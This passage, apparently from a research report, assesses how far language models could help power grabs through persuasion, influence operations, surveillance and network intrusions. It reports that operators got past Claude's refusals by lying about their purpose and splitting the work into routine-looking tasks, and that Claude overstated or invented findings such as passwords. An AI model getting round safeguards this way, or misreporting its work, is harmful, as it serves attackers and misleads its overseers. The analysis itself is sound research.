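| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved people's agreement with a position by about 13 to 14 points. The human debaters it beat included four world champions, who had helped choose the positions and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters were then coached by practising against the same AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. They improved by only one point, which could be chance.

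The AI's lead seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

Even the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, and thousands of copies can run at once. A campaign could therefore use the AI instead of hundreds of canvassers, at least in text, without the risk that some would object to the cause or talk about it.

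In the fourth experiment, AI also persuaded people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions later faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again. AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers had registered the main experiments in advance, but not this follow-up. They found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months.

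A candidate would therefore have to hold these conversations shortly before the election. A leader who spends years dismantling checks on power, as in Venezuela, would have to keep persuading the public. The researchers do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

### Why a steady average can hide unpredictable individuals

In a 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than human persuaders on all ten policy issues, and its lead was statistically clear in 45 of 49 subgroups. By that standard, AI persuades very dependably. But only 48% of people who initially opposed the position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders.

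An average can be steady even when individual results vary widely, because the variations largely cancel out. Suppose conversations with an AI shift opinions by 10 points on average, and individual shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points. About a third of people would move away from the AI's position, but the average shift among 10,000 people would fall between 9.5 and 10.5 points about 95% of the time. The experiments can't measure the effect on any one person, because nobody can both have the conversation and skip it.

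Reaching more people does not cancel out errors that affect all of them at once. A party that expected to match the Polish results in an American election would have fallen far short, however many voters it reached. If journalists exposed a network of chatbots mid-campaign, all of its conversations might become less persuasive.

Average persuasion rates are also of little use to plotters who need particular people. Suppose they must win over five hostile commanders, each as easy to persuade as a paid volunteer discussing policy. If each conversation independently has a 48% chance of success, the chance of winning over all five is under 3%. Real commanders would probably be harder to persuade, because they have far more to lose and are likely to trust people they know over a stranger in a chat window.

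In Naunihal Singh's account of coups, soldiers also care less about the merits of the cause than about which side they expect other soldiers to join. None of these experiments tested whether AI can change that expectation.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that models persuaded best when told to provide facts and evidence. Models given this instruction were 27% more persuasive than those simply told to be as persuasive as possible, but the instruction made the strongest persuaders less accurate. The researchers used a language model to rate 466,769 claims, after checking a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when it was told to use facts and 78% when it was given other instructions.

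The team also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Such a system would shift opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% across the conditions tested.

The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of supplying so many claims, rather than what makes the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Rand told Scientific American that a model starts inventing claims when it runs out of accurate evidence. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Rand attributes this to the models' training data.

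In the 2026 experiments, participants were about as likely to think a persuader had made things up when few of the persuader's claims were false as when many were.

Whether this inaccuracy makes AI unreliable for plotters depends on who would notice it. A covert propagandist may not care if a third of the claims are false, as long as readers believe them. A candidate whose official chatbot invents statistics could face embarrassment or a lawsuit. Officials and officers often know the subject better than the public, so they are more likely to catch a false claim and doubt the rest.

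### What paid volunteers leave untested

Everyone in all these experiments had agreed to take part, most of them for pay. A typical conversation in the 2026 policy experiments lasted 14 minutes, but people outside a survey can ignore a political chatbot or leave after one message. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they did not know how many people would choose to continue such a demanding discussion. In 2026 they added that platforms' identity checks may keep AI from reaching its intended audience, and that the number of people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

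A chatbot's effect on an election depends heavily on how many voters it reaches. As a rough example, suppose a chatbot talks to 5% of the voters in an electorate of 10 million, and one in 25 of those voters switches from the opponent to its candidate. Those 20,000 votes would change the margin between the two candidates by 0.4 percentage points if everyone votes, enough to swing only a very close election. If the chatbot reached half of the electorate, the margin would change by 4 points, enough to decide many elections.

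The calculation assumes that people vote as they said they would. Lin and colleagues recorded voting intentions, and Rand cautions that these "aren't the same as actual votes". Participants also knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, and secret persuasion might work better or worse.

Real voters hear many competing messages, as Vargiu and Nai note, but in these experiments no rival chatbot argued the other side in the same conversation. If both sides had equally persuasive AI, much of the effect might cancel out. The advantage could then go to the company that supplies the models because, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out, it can decide which positions they argue for. A government that already controls the press would face less competition than a challenger, so the results may apply better to that government than to a party in a free election.

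Some political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI in text conversations, but the evidence about real audiences comes largely from threat reports and is much weaker than the evidence from these experiments.

### A simulated attack on a corporate network

AISI also tests whether AI can break into computer networks. It built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

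Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

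Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. With three successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and with six, from 26% to 88%. The results on The Last Ones therefore do not by themselves establish that the later version is better, although its success on Cooling Tower suggests that it is.

The seven attempts that the first version failed to finish must have averaged about 18 steps. Such failures could still help plotters. Someone who wants an opponent's correspondence may not need control of the whole network, and an agent might reach the right files before it gets stuck. However, an agent that got that far would also leave more traces than one that failed immediately.

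The simulation made the attack easier than many real ones:

- AISI gave the model access to the network at the start;
- the network was small and had known weaknesses;
- nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them;
- the network had no defensive software;
- the model lost nothing by doing things that would set off security alerts.

AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended networks once someone has given it access, but AISI cannot say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A defence ministry should be a much harder target. But people seizing power also have weaker opponents, such as a local newspaper or a small opposition party, whose security may be closer to that of the simulated network. A leader already in office might not need to break into government systems.

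*AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, tested agents on networks with some defences. Agents sometimes got past the protection on individual computers, but their results varied greatly between runs, and they struggled with long sequences of actions after getting in. They left warning signs when defences were present. The researchers call current systems "far from reliable end-to-end attackers".

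When AISI had AI agents look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own systems, a basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity. This was one product in one exercise, but it suggests that organisations with only basic monitoring might not notice an agent, even when its activity leaves warning signs.

### How fast cyber time horizons are growing

AISI also estimates an 80% time horizon for cyber work from a larger set of separate tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes of a human expert's time.

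In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, it had revised its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether these results are exceptions or the start of faster growth.

The horizon estimates for the newest models in the study are very uncertain, for much the same reason as METR's estimates. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, so AISI can't tell from these tasks where either model begins to fail. Experts attempted just over a third of the study's tasks under timed conditions, and AISI relies on estimates of how long the rest take.

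AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Without the limit, the models would succeed so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what an attacker using more tokens could do on such tasks. In the network simulations, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit.

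Despite the larger budget, Mythos Preview finished the 20-hour network attack in only three to six attempts out of ten, though it never failed the separate tasks of eight to 12 hours. The network attack is longer and also requires an agent to use what it learns at one step in many later ones. Success on separate tasks can therefore overstate how dependably an agent would carry out a whole operation. Newer models have appeared since these tests and may well do better. AISI is building simulations with active defences, which would give a better idea of how agents might fare against a ministry.

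### Many failures or one mistake

Failed attempts do little harm to a mass persuasion campaign. If a chatbot talks to 1,000 people and 900 of them keep their opinions, its operator still gains 100 supporters. The operator doesn't need to know in advance who will change their mind, and one failed conversation rarely affects the next. Plotters could therefore let an AI persuade the public with little supervision, even though it fails with most people.

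An intruder needs only one success, so a low success rate can be enough if the target stays the same and nobody notices the failures, as in AISI's simulation. For example, an agent that succeeds on 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten if the attempts are independent.

Suppose instead that the agent keeps trying until it gets in or until defenders notice a failed attempt and shut it out. Its chance of eventually succeeding depends heavily on how often they notice:

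| Share of failed attempts that defenders notice | Chance that the agent eventually gets in |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

This simple model leaves out the consequences of detection for the plotters. Defenders who trace the intrusion may discover who ordered it, and an investigation could expose the rest of the plot. Records of real intrusions give some evidence of how often agents avoid detection outside a laboratory, but they omit the intrusions that nobody detected.

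Plotters can spread attempts to steal documents over months and stop at the first success, but they have no time for repeated attempts to disrupt communications on the morning of a coup. If an agent succeeds 60% of the time and the plan requires three independent attacks to work at the same hour, all three will succeed only about 22% of the time. The plotters would probably want human specialists ready to take over, who would have to know about the plan.

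## Reports of state propaganda and monitoring with language models

Volunteers in the persuasion experiments had already agreed to talk to a chatbot. A government running an influence operation, a covert and coordinated effort to shape what a public believes or does, first has to find an audience. Threat reports show that Russian, Chinese and Iranian operators use language models in these operations, mainly to write more text and to report to their superiors. Most of the operations that relied on fake accounts reached almost nobody.

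### How investigators find an operation

OpenAI has published threat reports since early 2024, and other developers, including Anthropic, do too. OpenAI's team consists of analysts, investigators and security engineers. They look for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging single requests, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). They also search social media and news sites for text that matches the model's output. Because they can read users' instructions, which often include drafts of internal reports, they learn things about an operation that outsiders seldom see.

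But OpenAI sees only what people do on its own service, so it misses any work with open-weight models on private computers. An operation may also use several models for different jobs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian account that asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini.

The operators OpenAI catches may also be less careful than the rest. A Russian group it exposed in October 2026 had used ChatGPT mostly to write up its work for its superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said in KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that this shortcut helped get the group caught.

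Operators' own reports are poor evidence of success. The same group asked ChatGPT to find incidents it could take credit for, even if it had played no part in them, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Investigators therefore need other evidence that the events took place. They also often can't establish who was in charge. OpenAI traced this group to Russia but did not identify its ultimate operators or disclose how many accounts it had banned.

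Developers also choose which cases to publish, and sometimes they have a stake in them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that criticised American data centres, on which OpenAI's business depends, and a network that falsely claimed ChatGPT's user data had leaked. OpenAI had an interest in associating such criticism with a foreign government, but it acknowledged that the operators were exploiting real public concerns and that their posts had drawn little or no response.

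Outsiders now have fewer official sources to check such reports against. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that three US agencies had cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence operations.

### Nine operations

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far material spreads, but not whether anyone believes it. Category 1 operations stay on one platform, and Category 2 operations use several platforms but find almost no real audience. Category 3 operations reach some real communities on several platforms, and Category 4 operations get into mainstream media. OpenAI gave its first Category 5 rating to an operation that drew public comment from politicians.

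| Operation and date of report | Likely source | What the model did | What people did | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helgoland Bite, June 2025 | Russia | Wrote and translated German posts, researched activists | Ran a Telegram channel and an X account | Limited reach |
| Nine-emdash Line, October 2025 | China | Wrote comments | Ran accounts that replied to each other | 2 |
| No Bell, February 2026 | Russia | Wrote articles about African politics | Edited them and placed them on news sites | Low 4 |
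| Fish Food, February 2026 | Rybar, a Russian media network | Translated and wrote posts | Ran accounts with large followings | High 3 |
| Campaign against Sanae Takaichi, February 2026 | Chinese law enforcement | Refused to plan it, edited a status report | Planned and ran it | Almost no views |
| Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs, June 2026 | China | Wrote comments and made images | Ran fake accounts | 1 |
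| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Russia | Wrote promotional posts | Built a website of mostly copied articles | Low 3 |
| Dark Clark, October 2026 | Russia | Wrote internal reports and some fake material | Ran a think tank and staged hoaxes | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines, October 2026 | Iran | Edited articles, drafted pitches, wrote comments | Offered articles to editors under seven false names | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

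### Who saw the material

Fake accounts often drew little engagement from outside their own networks. OpenAI found that in the Nine-emdash Line operation, the only replies to a post frequently came from other accounts in the network. The Stop News operation used an AI newsreader, but its main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, according to OpenAI (2025). The operation's most popular TikTok video had 63,300 views and its least popular had 87.

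One user in the Fish Food operation asked ChatGPT for seven posts in a single request, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The post on an account with more than 600,000 followers had over 150,000 views, while the post on an account with 827 followers had 57. Six posts are a small sample, but because they all came from one request, follower count explains the difference in views far better than the quality of the writing does.

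Operators did better when they persuaded editors to publish their articles. The Russian user behind No Bell wrote commentary that African news websites published under the name Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar who seems not to exist. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian operation Bogus Bylines placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The operation's social media comments drew little response.

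The Russian operators who promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel, did not need good writing to fill its website, because they largely copied the content. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that investigators checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One article about migration was attributed to an Australian food scientist.

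Dark Clark went further than any other operation OpenAI has caught. By their own account, the operators impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place. Polish media picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. In Bolivia, the group spread a fake recording about a plan to cut off La Paz's water, and the government had to deny it, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian article that relays NBC News.

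People did the most important work in this operation. The group ran a think tank whose employees in Latin America interviewed experts and wrote most of its reports, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. This precedent may be more useful to people plotting a power grab than anything ChatGPT wrote, because they could also use workers who don't share their aims and don't know enough to expose them.

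Influencers can also supply an audience. In October 2026, a Russian group that researchers call Storm-1516 used a new account with few followers to post two fake videos about a Democratic candidate for the US Senate. About 12 hours later, three large X accounts shared one of them. One of the two videos had roughly 857,000 views within a day, according to KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026). The research company Graphika thought the group had probably used AI to make the videos, but that would be video software, not a language model writing text.

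Even many fake posts can be a small part of what voters see. The monitoring company Cyabra examined about 274,000 posts on six American election campaigns in autumn 2026 and judged that one in nine showed signs of inauthentic activity. Yet real users accounted for 99.8% of views on X, according to UA.News' *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), citing the New York Times. Cyabra did not establish who ran the fake accounts or whether they changed any votes.

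Before Taiwan's local elections in November 2026, Taiwanese officials flagged nearly 2,700 accounts on Meta's Threads as part of a Chinese campaign. They said about 260 accounts had circulated over 2,150 AI-generated videos, many of them attacking the ruling party and its candidates, and had drawn 2.35 million comments and shares. Meta replied that none of the flagged accounts had posted about the election and that most had no followers, according to The News International's *Taiwan flags 2,700 China-linked Threads accounts ahead of Nov. 28 elections* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right without access to the accounts.

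### A propaganda site before and after AI

Researchers can study what operators published instead of relying on the operators' claims. BBC journalists and Clemson researchers exposed DCWeekly.org in December 2023 as part of a Russian-backed network. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares nearly 23,000 of the site's articles from before and after its operators began using AI tools. The operators doubled their output, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) reports that readers found the later articles no less credible or persuasive.

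This is better evidence of dependable help than any threat report offers. Using technology from 2023, the operators produced more articles, thousands in all, without an apparent loss of quality. But a comparison over time can't exclude other causes, such as a larger budget or more staff, and this one covers a single site. Doubling the number of articles also may not double the number of readers, and the operations in OpenAI's cases usually lacked readers.

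### The operation that ChatGPT refused to plan

In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The user proposed posting negative comments from fake accounts, making complaints in the name of foreign residents and accusing her of far-right sympathies. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT had refused to advise on the plan.

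At the end of October, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on a campaign that was clearly the same one. The report followed most of the original outline and named a hashtag. OpenAI's investigators found the hashtag on several platforms from late October, next to memes that made the planned accusations. They concluded that the operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Some of the cartoons were labeled as AI-generated, but they did not seem to come from OpenAI's models.

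The campaign failed anyway. No YouTube video that OpenAI found had more than four views, and its most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user said platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, a problem that a more helpful model would not have solved.

ChatGPT had refused the plan, but it edited the user's reports on such operations. This fits Hall's finding that models tend to comply when a harmful project is presented as routine office work. The reports also suggest that AI had done little to replace people. According to one, 300 operators worked on influence operations in the user's province alone, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere.

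Their output was large, but most of it drew little engagement. One unit recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (less than 0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments.

Low engagement matters less when the aim is to silence someone, because a post that only its target reads can still frighten them. According to the user's reports, some Chinese dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up. OpenAI could not verify most of these claims, and three of the targets it checked were still active on X at the end of November 2025. It did find traces of other harassment, including a fake obituary for the activist Jie Lijian that matched the user's description.

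Linvill draws a similar distinction for Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese network, in the Associated Press's *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026). He said the network had no chance of tipping a real political debate, but had been more effective at suppressing information by harassing Chinese people abroad. Someone consolidating power might value suppression more than persuasion, because scaring a few hundred organisers is easier than convincing millions of voters.

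### What GoLaxy claimed and what it had

Personal profiles could make both persuasion and harassment more precise. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University revealed internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and military institutions. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes GoLaxy's method as collecting social media data, building profiles of targeted users, and then engaging and manipulating them through AI personas. The company called its product the Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro.

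The documents are good evidence that GoLaxy collected data. Benson and Goldstein wrote in an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that it had profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and over 2,000 other American public figures, as well as more than 5,000 Taiwanese accounts. It also had charts showing Taiwanese government institutions and their political leanings. The Record describes screenshots with recognisable names and faces.

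The evidence that the personas worked is much weaker. In a report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, the New York Times described the ability to reshape public opinion as something the company claimed in private. A firm that sells to the state has reason to exaggerate, and a profile of a politician doesn't show that a chatbot won the politician's trust. Personal tailoring also added very little in the UK persuasion experiments, which is another reason for doubt.

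GoLaxy and researchers also disagree about where the company has used the system. Defense One (2025) reports that researchers believe GoLaxy has run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan. GoLaxy denied providing technical support for activities in either place. Benson and Goldstein found no sign of active use beyond the Indo-Pacific. Defense One also notes that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control of the company.

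### Models that watch critics

Profiles are useful to a repressive government even if no chatbot uses them, because officials can act on them directly. To monitor critics, somebody has to read what people write, decide who matters and alert the authorities, and a language model could do much of the reading.

OpenAI has caught several users trying to build or sell tools of this kind. In February 2025, it disclosed that a group linked to China had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales descriptions for a social media monitoring tool. The group claimed that the tool sent real-time reports about protests in the West to Chinese security services, according to KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). OpenAI also reports that Chinese government entities asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for an "early warning" system. The system would have tracked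 the travel of people whom the authorities classed as high-risk and related to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

In June 2026, OpenAI reported another request, from users whose vocabulary suggested ties to China's public security system. They asked for the design of a system that would gather "harmful" material from "key persons" on social media, analyse their videos and send out risk alerts. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but did not explain how to collect it. This omission would have hindered the users only if they needed help with collection. The advice on storage could still have helped them, because storing data takes much the same skills whether or not it is lawful.

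None of these cases shows ChatGPT itself sorting citizens' posts. The closest evidence comes from the law enforcement user, whose reports described systematic use of AI to monitor and profile targets. The user claimed that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, on their own computers. OpenAI could not confirm this. If the claim is true, no foreign developer could have observed or stopped the work, but experiments do not show that officers relied on these models every day.

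For-profit firms are embedded in the Chinese state's censorship, surveillance and propaganda because the party and state could not control online discussion by themselves, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026). The operators behind Data Center Bandwagon probably belonged to such a firm, with provincial governments as its clients. A leader elsewhere might also be able to buy monitoring from a company without first winning over the police, but the company's staff would then learn whom the leader wanted to watch.

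### Who bears the cost of a false alarm

The operators' claims about monitoring do not show how often their models flagged the wrong person. Such errors can easily outnumber correct alerts because serious opponents are rare. Suppose a government scans the posts of 10 million people, 1,000 of whom are organising against it. If its model flags 90% of the organisers and 1% of everyone else, it will flag 900 organisers and almost 100,000 other people, so fewer than one alert in 100 will be correct.

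A court that cared about innocence could not use such a list, but a repressive government might find it useful because it narrows 10 million people to about 101,000. If each case took ten minutes to check, ten clerks working 40 hours a week could check them all in about ten months. Without the model, the task would need far more people.

Errors in the list mostly harm the people on it. In one report, the law enforcement user described how a young woman in China was arrested and interrogated on suspicion of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. In another, the user described how officers might make false accusations about a suspect to an employer or landlord. A person a model had wrongly flagged could lose a job this way and never learn why, and the officers would have little reason to correct the record.

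False alarms may even help the government. If people know that a harmless remark can lead to a police visit, they may avoid politics altogether, and opponents of the government will find it harder to learn how many of them there are.

Governments can also exploit false alarms in systems that others run. The law enforcement user claimed that operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies to trigger the platform's automatic penalties. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints, but X had restricted his account by late November 2025. A state can use this tactic without a reliable model of its own if it can predict the mistakes that a platform's system will make.

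A ruler can tolerate only so many errors. If the police punish obedient people nearly as often as rebellious ones, people have less reason to obey. Repeatedly flagging the ruler's own supporters can also turn them into opponents. The model in the example still misses 100 organisers. The government could catch more of them by lowering the threshold, but it would then have many more innocent people to check. Officers plotting a coup are unlikely to discuss it in public posts, so even a very accurate model for monitoring social media could miss the people most able to remove the ruler.

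## Reports of state cyber operations with language models

Officers discuss a coup, or a plan to stop one, in private, so anyone who wants to read their messages usually has to break into a phone, mailbox or network. In 2024, AI developers reported that state-linked hackers were using language models mainly for research, translation and short pieces of code. By the end of 2026, security companies were describing campaigns in which a few people directed agents that issued most of the commands.

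In early November 2025, Google (2025) reported that attackers had begun experimenting with malware that uses AI to change its own code, and were no longer using AI just to save time on familiar tasks. Eight days later, Anthropic disclosed a campaign in which, by its account, Claude had done most of the work.

Such campaigns are probably still a small part of AI misuse by hackers. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that 67.3% of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's data used AI to write malicious software. Only 6.5% used it to help move through a network they had already entered.

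### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but didn't give a number or name the victims. If a handful means five, the group got into about one target in six.

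The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The group's software divided each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude at once. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort.

People kept the decisions that mattered most. They chose the targets, approved the move from studying a target to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords, and decided which data to take. In one example from Anthropic, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a stolen database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results.

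Anthropic inferred Claude's share of the work from the pace, volume and pattern of its requests, but did not publish a calculation. A share of activity is also a poor measure of who contributed most to the outcome. An agent that makes hundreds of useless attempts accounts for more of the activity than one that succeeds at once, and a person who chooses the target in a single sentence accounts for very little.

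Claude also frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported obtaining passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check all its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. An operator can test a password by trying to log in. But Claude also sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service, and the only way to check whether it overlooked an important document is to read the ones it set aside. Plotters who relied on an agent to search an opponent's correspondence would have the same problem.

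Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the operators got past this by deceiving it about who they were and what the work was for. Each job also looked legitimate on its own, much like the routine technical requests that all the models in Hall's dictatorship test complied with. Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the operation from its volume of activity. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations, cutting the campaign short.

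### Disputes over the evidence

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that outside researchers were more cautious than Anthropic about the campaign's importance. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* also reports doubts about how autonomous the campaign was.

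Critics complained most about what Anthropic had left out. Investigators usually publish indicators of compromise, traces that other organisations can look for on their own networks. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* identifies these as the chief omission. One security consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* also noted that Anthropic gave no hint of how it had identified the group. Without such evidence, outsiders could not check the attribution or the 80% to 90% estimate.

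Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attacked Anthropic's motives, telling an alarmed US senator that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies that shape them. Anthropic does have an interest in how governments regulate AI, but that doesn't make its account false.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont thought existing defences would probably detect the open-source tools involved, according to Digitpatrox's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*. This is compatible with much of what Anthropic reported. The company acknowledged that the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary tools, and said the new element was how AI coordinated them.

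Anthropic published indicators for several newer cases in September 2026, which answers part of the complaint. Companies that did not supply the models have since described similar campaigns. Their reports make it more plausible that agents can do most of the work in an intrusion, but they can't confirm Anthropic's estimate for GTG-1002. Companies that sell security products also have their own reasons to emphasise the threat.

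### State-linked campaigns in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic selected the most notable cases, not typical ones. In October 2026, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike each reported a Chinese campaign, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026) and Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The groups behind both campaigns used ARTEX, free software that lets a language model run security-testing tools and divides the work among several agents.

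| Campaign | Likely operator | Organisations targeted | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian state-linked group | More than 20 | Mail records from at least eight, among other thefts |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group, sponsor unclear | About 50 | At least three |
| Storm-0940 | Chinese state-aligned group | Hundreds | High-level access at "many", though most attempts failed |
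| Vapor Panda | China-linked espionage group | More than 200 | Nine confirmed, about 140 including probable cases |

CrowdStrike confirmed in its report that Vapor Panda had been active inside nine organisations. The company later told the news site CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140 targets, including cases in which the company had only moderate confidence, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The two figures imply success rates of under 5% and about 70%, respectively. The targets included one European country's presidency, prime minister's office and foreign ministry. CrowdStrike said the group had compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East and telecom companies in three countries.

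Vapor Panda's agents could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a person at a keyboard. But a human operator stepped in at decision points and sometimes supplied the information that made an intrusion possible. For the intrusion into a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent data stolen in 2022 and a key from a 2024 leak, which the agent used to read officials' mail and reach the internal network. The intrusion thus depended on the results of years of earlier spying, which a newly formed group of plotters would not have.

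Storm-0940 sometimes obtained high-level access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it. But CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* reports that most of the group's targeting failed. Its most valuable victim was ConnectWise, an IT services company whose stolen credentials gave the attackers a route to its customers. The security firm Huntress saw successful sign-ins at more than 300 customer accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. The attackers went through the customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which suggested an ordinary script. AI may therefore have contributed little to these sign-ins, the largest figure in the case.

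Microsoft also cautioned that a successful sign-in doesn't prove that anyone took data, according to *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026). The Chinese Embassy in Washington rejected the allegations.

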